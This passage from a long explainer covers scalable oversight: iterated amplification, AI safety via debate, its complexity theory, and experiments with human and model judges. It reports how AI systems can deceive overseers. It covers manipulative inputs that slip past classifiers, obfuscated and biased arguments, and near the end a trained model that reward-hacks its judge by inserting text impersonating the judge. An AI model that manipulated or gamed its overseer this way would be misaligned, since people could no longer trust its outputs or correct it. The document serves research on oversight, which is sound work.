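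Dai and Saunders were careful readers with the whole text in front of them, but the original passage had confused them both, and Dai guessed that it had confused more than 80% of its readers. Dai had assumed that the description of the user's values would include uncertainty, because leaving it out seemed too obvious a mistake. Christiano also said that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible, so in 2018 nobody could have written that part of the manual.

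### The dispute over human reasoning

Saunders concluded that low-bandwidth oversight no longer fits the description "AI learns to reason from humans", because people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would then learn from that explicit reasoning. He therefore treated the hope that the AI would pick up human common sense as an argument for high-bandwidth oversight only.

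A commenter found the distinction between high and low bandwidth messy, since 15-minute subtasks already require a lot of explicit reasoning, especially if adding workers is supposed to keep improving the result. People reason explicitly all the time, and breaking a problem into steps isn't considered a weakness in a mathematician. The commenter argued that if no amount of explicit work could match the results of tacit knowledge, this would be a serious flaw in HCH at any bandwidth. The commenter also expected explicit reasoning to be easier to predict than intuition.

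Another participant agreed that the difference is one of degree, but pointed out that a low-bandwidth scheme can force people to reason explicitly even where they think intuition works better. The first commenter later took a more moderate position, expecting that the system might need theories of expected value that people could barely follow even with a long explanation. If so, much of the hoped-for predictability would be lost.

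The commenter is right that there is no sharp boundary, as the page combinations in the contract also suggest. Saunders's warning still holds because the degree matters so much. A lawyer who can use most of what she knows about reading a clause when she sees seven pages can use very little of it when she sees three words.

### Whether the handicap leaves a competitive system

If the lost abilities can't be recovered with a reasonable amount of resources, iterated amplification fails to meet even its own modest standard of matching a known unsafe method, because a rival who trains on whole sentences never loses them. Christiano suggested there might be thousands of such risks, one for each important human ability that fails to carry over, from negotiating treaties to anticipating problems five years ahead. Dai thought many of these abilities had substitutes, such as learning from historical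 data. He was most concerned about learning people's values and about philosophical judgement, because he thought some of the main substitutes rely on them.

In 2019, after Hubinger (evhub) published *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Dai asked him about low-bandwidth overseers. Hubinger said that such an overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive, though it would be nice if it worked. He preferred to handle strange, manipulative inputs with something like a filtered version of HCH. He also expected the human to drop out fairly early, once the model had learned to split tasks properly and could consult copies of itself. Dai asked whether anyone had written up the case against low-bandwidth oversight and whether Christiano agreed with it. Dai recalled that Christiano was still evenly split between the two kinds of overseer when he last discussed them.

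Unlike cutting up the input, filtering would let the translator keep her whole sentence, but something has to recognise the attacks. If people or copies of them read each input in full, they are exposed to any attack it contains, and if they read only fragments, they may miss an attack that works only as a whole. A separately trained classifier can process the whole input and can't be persuaded the way a person can, but it can still make mistakes. If training rewards the model for corrupting its overseer, it also rewards the model for finding inputs that the classifier lets through.

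## How a debate judge can settle a long argument by checking a small part

In a low-bandwidth scheme, the mistake about the contract goes unnoticed unless some copy of the overseer asks about the word "fee". In debate, an opponent wins by finding the mistake. The judge still reads very little, so debate uses little bandwidth in Saunders's sense, the amount an overseer takes in per judgement. But two AI systems that have seen the whole task choose what the judge reads.

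### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most useful true things.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training makes each of them better at winning.

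The same model can play both sides, so it always faces an opponent of equal strength. A reward model trained on human verdicts can judge most of the debates. After training, users only need the answer from step 2.

In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob debate where a user should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska. The debaters follow a single line of argument until one of them has no answer, rather than listing all the merits of each place.

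Debate saves the judge a lot of reading when the full argument is large. Suppose the case for an answer is a tree of claims ten levels deep, in which every claim rests on ten more. Checking the 10¹⁰ claims at the bottom level, at a minute each, would take one person about 19,000 years of nonstop work. In a debate, Alice lists the ten claims that support her answer, and Bob picks the one he thinks is false. Alice supports that one with ten more, Bob picks again, and after ten rounds they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The judge has followed ten claims, or read a hundred if she also looked at the ones Bob didn't pick. Bob has good reason to attack the weakest claim, so if the one he picks holds up, the others probably would too.

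All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

### The contract, with an opponent

Suppose both debaters have read a 200-page contract. Alice says that leaving it costs $2 million and quotes the clause on page 43. Bob says that it costs $5 million, because page 143 redefines "fee". The judge reads these two short passages and decides for Bob. If Alice objects that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", Bob has to show that the context doesn't require a different meaning, and the judge reads a third passage.

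The judge did not have to suspect the word herself. In iterated amplification, a person, or a model imitating one, has to think of the right subquestions. Irving and colleagues point out that debate can work even when no human could think of those subquestions.

The judge still has to trust the quotation. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal parts of a document that is too long to show in full, but only if they can't fake those parts. Software, rather than Bob, should therefore fetch page 143. The method also works only if Bob disagrees. If he has missed the definition too, both debaters will tell the judge $2 million.

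### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues compare debate with older results in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer only questions that are easy to solve.

A single adviser lets H answer questions whose solutions are easy to check. To show that a giant sudoku has a solution, the adviser hands over a completed grid and H checks it. Questions like this make up the class NP. For a question q, the answer is yes when

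there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts.

An opponent adds a second condition:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

Alice now needs a statement x that Bob can't defeat with any reply y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A full justification would cover an astronomical number of possible games, but two perfect players can settle it by playing one game, and a novice can count the score.

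For a more concrete case, suppose Alice claims that there are 50,847,535 primes below a billion, which is one too many. She also has to say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds she is defending a claim about a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count Alice gave before the split, and test one number for primality.

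The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly. Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows the right count for it. (Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, although nearly all researchers expect that it is.)

The theorem also assumes that the judge applies H without error. Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by what they already believe, and that in a debate of 100 statements a person might understand only three at a time. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and it isn't clear that a dispute about them can always be narrowed to one claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explicitly assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical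 result that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and describes the results from earlier trials with judges as mixed.

### Recognising a digit from six pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained one small neural network to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke, and another to do it from four. Each network then judged debates without seeing the rest of the image.

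Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels of the stroke to the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. In the main version, the liar had to name a wrong digit at the start and stick to it. In a harder version, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

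| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures are the share of images on which the judge reached the correct digit. The last column flatters debate somewhat, because there the judge compared only the two digits that the debaters had named, whereas without a debate it had to choose among ten. The middle column makes the fairer comparison, and debate still added 11.5 and 15 points. (The researchers did help the liar in the last column, by letting it try all nine wrong digits and counting a win if any of them succeeded.)

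In most successful lies, the liar passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The rules let debaters reveal only pixels of the pen stroke, so when the liar called a 5 an 8, the honest debater couldn't point to the gap where an 8 would have ink.

A search program, not a trained model, chose each pixel for both debaters by trying thousands of continuations against the judge. The experiment supports the idea that well-chosen evidence favours the truth, but it doesn't test whether training produces honest debaters.

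### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano later tried debate with people arguing about physics problems, and fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For example, a dishonest debater could use a word ambiguously and decide later what it meant. They added cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. If Alice says "fee" in the first round, Bob can ask the saved copy which meaning she intended. The copy has no information about the later debate, so it can't pick the answer that would help her now.

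In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported another problem, the obfuscated argument, for which they had no fix. In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. A dishonest debater says that it has none, and splits that claim into two, that it has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one is false could find the factors by repeating the process. They didn't think this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring.

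A more general recipe works in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is, so exactly one is false. Neither debater knows which. Bob's opponent can divide each assertion in a similar way, using a new uncertain statement. After 20 levels she has 1,048,576 assertions, exactly one of which is false. Bob knows that F is false, but if he picks an assertion at random, his chance of finding the flaw is about one in a million.

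Now suppose Alice gives an honest argument with a million steps, and a dishonest Bob says it must have a flaw somewhere. The judge sees much the same thing as before. One debater says the argument is sound, the other says it isn't, and almost every step the judge could check is correct.

Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. An honest expert may sense that something is wrong with such an argument, but if that sense comes from having worked through hundreds of problems, she may be unable to convey it to the judge.

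Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust an argument only if checking random steps would find a flaw when there was one, either because the argument is short or because it takes many flaws to make it fail. In complexity theory terms, debaters limited to polynomial time reach only the class MA, in which one adviser writes out the whole argument and a judge with access to random numbers checks it. Debate can still help people verify arguments too long to read, but these arguments may have to be small compared with the computation spent on training. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified in this way, and that iterated amplification might have the same limitation.

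### Debate about a procedure both sides can run

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. It covers questions that a known step-by-step procedure can answer, where some steps may need human judgement. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

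Slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the simplest version. Suppose the procedure has a million steps and Alice says that it ends in "yes".

1. Alice writes down the state that she says the procedure has reached halfway through.
2. Bob has run the procedure himself, so he can see whether her state is right. If it is wrong, there is an error in the first half, and otherwise the error is in the second.
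3. He asks for the midpoint of the half with the error, and they repeat this until they have two states one step apart.

After about 20 rounds, the judge checks whether that one step leads from the first state to the second. This may take a single human judgement.

For a procedure with T steps that uses S units of memory, the debaters' work grows roughly in proportion to T log T and the judge's total checking in proportion to S log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. During training, the models predict how a person would answer whenever the procedure needs a human judgement, so only the judge's own questions take up human time.

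Irving and colleagues left randomness as an open problem. If each step involves some chance, a liar can pick a lucky outcome every time, so that each step looks plausible but the overall result is extremely unlikely. The 2023 protocols allow for human judgements that vary at random, and under them the honest debater wins much more often than the liar.

These protocols avoid obfuscated arguments by limiting what can be debated. Bob can locate the error because he has run the same procedure and knows what every state should be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this therefore requires models that can write out their reasoning in a form people could check with enough care and time. A translator who knows that a phrase sounds wrong, but can't say why, has no such procedure. The slides list obfuscated arguments as future work.

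A single adviser can also prove the answer to any problem in PSPACE if the judge may ask it random questions, as Shamir proved in 1992. But that method needs a complete mathematical definition of the problem, so it fails when some steps depend on human judgement, which nobody can write out as a formula. This limitation is the main theoretical reason for having a second debater.

### Estimating how likely each claim is

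In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which deals with obfuscated arguments more directly. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, and doesn't have to say which one is false. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw in her own argument is, she has trouble telling which of Bob's estimates to attack.

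The guarantee covers only stable arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims don't change the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes two further limitations. First, the guarantee holds on average over many questions, so debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction. Second, Bob has a winning reply to each dishonest strategy Alice could use, but that reply can depend on her strategy in complicated ways, which makes it harder to learn in training.

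Li and colleagues devised a protocol for the same class of problems that removes both limitations. Honest play is the best strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity is above a limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities given by the same calculation, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. After d levels, a human checks the last claim.

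The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, the reciprocal of Bob's chance of hitting a false subclaim if he samples in the best possible way and the errors are as hard to hit as they can be. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 research papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob catches Alice about one time in four by checking one of the 66 at random, and the sensitivity is about 4. If she says that only 50 papers support it, one false subclaim is enough to overturn the result, so Bob's chance of hitting it is one in 50 and the sensitivity is 50.

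Over d levels, a single run catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 4 and ten levels, Bob needs about a million runs, compared with roughly 10²⁰ claims at the bottom of a tree that splits 99 ways at each level. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better on such a tree. The bound applies to the total number of checks by Bob and the judge, so Bob can do most of the searching himself if he can predict the judge's answers.

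They consider it natural to rule out sensitive arguments, since people should distrust a conclusion that depends on every one of many uncertain judgements. But honest arguments about contracts are often sensitive. Alice needs one true claim to show that page 143 redefines "fee", which gives a sensitivity of 1, but she needs 200 true claims to show that no page redefines it, which gives a sensitivity of 200. If the limit on sensitivity were below 200, she would lose the second argument even if she were right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivated their 2023 protocols with contracts in which a single misplaced comma had cost millions, but stable arguments are a poor fit for such contracts.

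Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether an argument needs a second debater if it is stable, meaning that its conclusion stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. They object that debate requires two equally capable models, one of them truthful. Training a model against itself largely meets the first requirement, but nothing guarantees that either side is truthful unless lying is harder than refuting a lie. Chen and colleagues prove that one adviser is enough for stable arguments. In one of their protocols, the number of judgements the judge must check grows in proportion to 1/ε. That protocol is secure only against liars with limited computing power.

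They suggest that repeating questions, or asking several people, could make many tasks robust enough. That would reduce ordinary human mistakes but wouldn't help much with the contract. If the judge asks three people about each of the 200 pages and takes the majority answer, two wrong answers out of 600 can still hide the definition if both are about the page it's on.

### How many bits the judge has to read

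*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the effort human oversight takes. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. The measure excludes whatever the judge doesn't read, and the full debate can be far longer.

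If the answer can depend on every one of the question's n bits, and a circuit with s logic gates can compute it, then

log₂ n ≤ DQC ≤ log₂ s + 3.

The lower bound follows from counting the places a judge could look. After reading each bit, she can look in one of two places next, depending on the bit's value. The number of possible next places therefore doubles with each bit, and the total is less than 2^ℓ if she reads ℓ bits. If the total is less than n, some bit of the question could never affect her verdict.

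For the upper bound, Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Such a gate exists only if Alice has made a mistake. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs.

The main theorem is that the questions a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a reference sheet of limited length that is the same for all questions of size n. The proof of one direction starts with the 2018 debate, in which the judge may have to read a long transcript. Alice writes out the judge's own calculation and Bob points to a single error in it, so the judge doesn't have to do the whole calculation herself. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would save her at most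 a few bits on questions that depend on all their input.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a judge needs only about 20 queries to settle a question of a million bits, however complex the problem. That figure is the lower bound, since log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20. The upper bound for a circuit with a trillion gates is 43. The theorem for PSPACE allows any fixed multiple of log n, so the number could be several times 20, which is still very few for a question of that length.

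A bit is much smaller than anything a person reads, though, and the measure leaves out the time it takes to understand a claim. The proofs also assume that the judge makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob doesn't need unlimited power if he can run the circuit himself, but he would need it for the hardest problems in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the number of queries stays as low with realistic debaters, and whether debates between actual language models behave this way.

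### Debate and the three meanings of bandwidth

In the first sense of bandwidth, how much the overseer takes in, a debate judge can come close to the low-bandwidth overseer. The 43 bits in the example above lie between the 27 that Christiano thought fairly safe and the 100 he thought fairly unsafe. A judge who reads ten ordinary sentences takes in far more than 100 bits. Debaters also write whatever they think will win, so nobody can test their messages in advance. Irving and colleagues thought a single short sentence was unlikely to corrupt a judge, and they expected the opponent to expose an attempt spread over several sentences. The opponent can do this only if the judge is still willing to listen.

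Debate falls between judging steps and judging results. The judge often examines one step of an argument, but she rewards or punishes a debater for its whole performance. The argument also needn't follow the reasoning that led the debater to its answer. Doubly-efficient debate is closer to process supervision, because the dispute is about the steps of a procedure that people would endorse.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding each statement separately, with a different pair of agents at every step, so that later agents would have no reason to defend an earlier lie. But the judge would then have to evaluate statements in the middle of a debate. An amateur can tell who won a game of Go but usually can't tell which moves were mistakes.

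The third meaning of bandwidth is how much feedback the judge gives, and debate is at the low end. The verdict is one bit, however long the debate, and it carries nearly a full bit of information when the debaters are evenly matched. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting the judge give a score between −1 and 1, because under win-or-lose rules a debater who is already losing risks little by trying a misleading argument.

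## What experiments with debate judges have found

The guarantees for debate assume a judge who makes no mistakes. Researchers have tested debate with fallible judges, both people with opinions and models with blind spots. Their experiments differ most in what the judge can see besides the debate. This is bandwidth in Saunders's sense, how much the overseer takes in per judgement, and it largely determines how to interpret a good result.

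### Judges who hadn't read the story

Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about long stories. The researcher Julian Michael describes the usual setup in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't read. Each debater argues for one of two answers and can show the judge certified quotations, so the judge has some evidence that neither side could have invented.

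The standard baseline is consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer and no opponent replies. The expert is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the expert would do no better than guessing. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, in which a person hears only the model's case for its output.

In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this advantage appeared with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Judges became more accurate as the debaters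 became more persuasive, which fits the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Human judges outperformed model judges in every format the study tested.

### Finding evidence and checking it

A debater can help a judge by giving her information or by improving her reasoning, and an experiment that hides the text from the judge doesn't separate the two. If Bob quotes page 143 to a judge who has never seen the contract, he tells her something she couldn't have known, but a good search tool would have done the same. If she already has the clause and the definition in front of her, he can help only with her reasoning.

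In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage over consultancy weakens when the judge can see the passage. They conclude that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than checking it better. They also cite two 2022 trials by Parrish and colleagues in which debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Those debates lasted only one or two turns, which may also help explain the result.

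In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, and found smaller gains over consultancy. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model.

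Retrieval is still useful to an overseer who has 15 minutes to review a 200-page contract and needs to find the relevant page. The hidden-text experiments are fairly direct evidence that debate can help with this, but much weaker evidence that it can help an overseer who has read everything and can't follow it.

### Judges who could see the whole task

Elasky and colleagues withheld no information from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In debate, a critic running on the same strong model chose whether to argue for or against the solution. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the answer it chose and there is no critic. This baseline is a stricter test of debate than ordinary consultancy, which may perform poorly partly because half the consultants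 have to defend answers they wouldn't have given.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect",

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the times the judge rightly gave that verdict, FP the times the judge wrongly gave it, and FN the times the judge wrongly withheld it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

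| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge's own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

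The last column gives the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the participants had written. In the two pairings that gained nothing, judges checked less after a critic had spoken and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself.

The critics in those two pairings also had little to add, because they were about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones as a judge who saw the solution alone. In the other three pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge, and judges who saw its opening statement came within three points of the critic's own score. The critic's skill therefore seems to roughly limit what debate can achieve. Every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this didn't predict where debate would help.

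Most of the improvement came from catching errors. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Catching errors is more valuable in training than avoiding mistaken rejections, because approving a wrong solution reinforces it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

Only five pairings were tested, and the three successful ones were also the most capable. The 14-point Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, mainly because consultancy improved. In June 2026 the same three researchers added a mathematics setting in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and described the condition as a threshold in the judge's capability. The researchers say raw capability doesn't predict the split, and Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles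 alone but still gained 14 points. With so little data, it's hard to say whether the judge's general ability matters or only its habit of checking.

### Judges who begin with a false belief

Carro and colleagues gave their judges no document to consult. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each pair with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. The study had five conditions and 507 participants, none of them experts.

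The researchers recruited participants so that about half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to accept a false statement about American policy on them. Participants chose a statement both before and after the debate.

| What participants saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
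| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with a related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Only the change in the second row is statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate, which is a problem if their judgements are used to train a model.

The rise of 16 points is less impressive given where the groups started. The debate group began almost nine points below the level of guessing, while the consultancy group began at about 50%, so the debate group had more room to improve. The participants who answered a related question also started near 50% and finished at about the same level as the debate group. It is fairer to compare final accuracy, which was about 58% after reading a debate and 49% after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2025 and found smaller gains among people who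 started with higher accuracy.

Judges who were highly confident after the debate were right more often. Among everyone who judged a debate on the same question, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right. Among those at least 85% confident, 75.0% were right, but only 27.6% of the judgements were that confident. Developers could perhaps train only on the confident judgements, though they would then discard most of the judgements they had paid for.

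Model judges gave mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that wasn't quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had less to learn from a debate than the participants did, and it could still lead them to abandon a right answer.

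To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers also assigned beliefs to the model judges, some true and some false. Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate after a debate if its assigned belief was true, and less accurate if it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. The researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it for good reasons, so a judge that didn't change its mind may simply have been following the first instruction.

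### Juries and shared mistakes

Voting among several judges corrects independent mistakes but not shared ones, as with the copies in iterated amplification. It can also make shared mistakes more frequent. If each judge is right only 40% of the time on some misleading kind of question, a majority vote of three judges is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of seven is right 29% of the time.

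A debater trying to win has an incentive to steer towards questions that mislead everyone. Voudouris, Witte and Akata call for solutions to this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk, and predict that a majority vote preserves any error that most jurors share.

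Carro and colleagues tested several juries by regrouping the people who had judged debates. A simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the best result in the human experiments. Most of the rise after the debate came from the debate itself, since individuals in the same conditions were right 61.3% of the time afterwards, about four points less than the weighted jury.

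Discussing the debate in groups did not make people more accurate. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Among model judges, discussion mostly produced conformity. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that was the only one with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge that was the only one with a wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. Requiring consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven gave no reliable benefit, with or without discussion.

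Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, which improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. This supports the argument for diversity, but the judges in those panels also had different demographic personas, so the improvement may not be due to the mix of models. Voudouris and colleagues warn that debaters could look for claims that a particular jury gets wrong. Carro's debaters couldn't do this because the researchers had fixed their statements in advance.

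### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) measured how far a debater's style can shift a verdict. It used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had found guilty. The judge hadn't read the story and learned about the case only from the debaters, who weren't allowed to invent facts.

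The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias. Some versions returned to one of the debater's early points to anchor the judge on it. Others contained logical fallacies, used professional-sounding jargon, or were simply longer. Each technique appeared equally often on the truthful side and the lying side. The 369 participants each judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

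The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If half the judges would otherwise have believed Alice, about 59% would believe her when she uses one of these techniques and about 41% when Bob does. The individual techniques had estimated effects of 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. This selection favours finding an effect, so typical rhetoric may be weaker. However, nobody had trained these debaters to win, and a model that has learned from many thousands of verdicts might find better techniques than the four taken from the literature on bias.

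Only about three in ten participants correctly identified the manipulated side, and they chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%). People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards such evidence, but people who were already reasoning well may have been more likely to notice it.

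The paper also reports that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is weaker evidence that speaking order matters than it seems, because the order was fixed for each story. The honest side went first in two stories and second in the other two, and the stories where it went second may just have been harder. The two figures average 52%, so overall the judges were hardly better than chance at telling a culprit from a plausible suspect.

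### Training the debaters

None of these experiments used debaters trained to win debates before a judge. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, in which debaters are rewarded for whatever persuades the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that this training could make a judge more accurate. It used the hidden-story questions, so some of the improvement could again come from better retrieval.

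Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition mathematics to compare debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model rather than a person supplies the reward. Nothing was hidden from the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The trained model was of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class and soon became better than the judge at the task.

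In a debate, the model first played Alice and wrote a solution, then played Bob and criticised it. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on whether Alice's final answer was right. If it judged her right in six of them, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The ordinary RLAIF runs did not include Bob. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement and, in one further run, to train the model directly.

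Without Bob, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Alice began inserting comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, the judge stayed about as reliable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak. The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% for ordinary RLAIF, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on the answer key, so debate recovered

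(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of what the weak judge had cost. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

Some of that stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so the same number of steps put less pressure on the model to exploit the judge. Slower learning would delay hacking even if Bob's criticism were useless, but it explains the higher peak less well. Bob's training also seemed to matter, because in preliminary runs with a ready-made critic that didn't learn, debate did no better than ordinary RLAIF.

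Training overrode some of the instructions in the prompts. One version asked Bob to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on Alice losing, and by the end of training he rarely confirmed anything. The override helped when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training brought her accuracy back to nearly the usual peak, since being right was the easier way to win. The researchers call this a mild test because misalignment created by a prompt is shallow.

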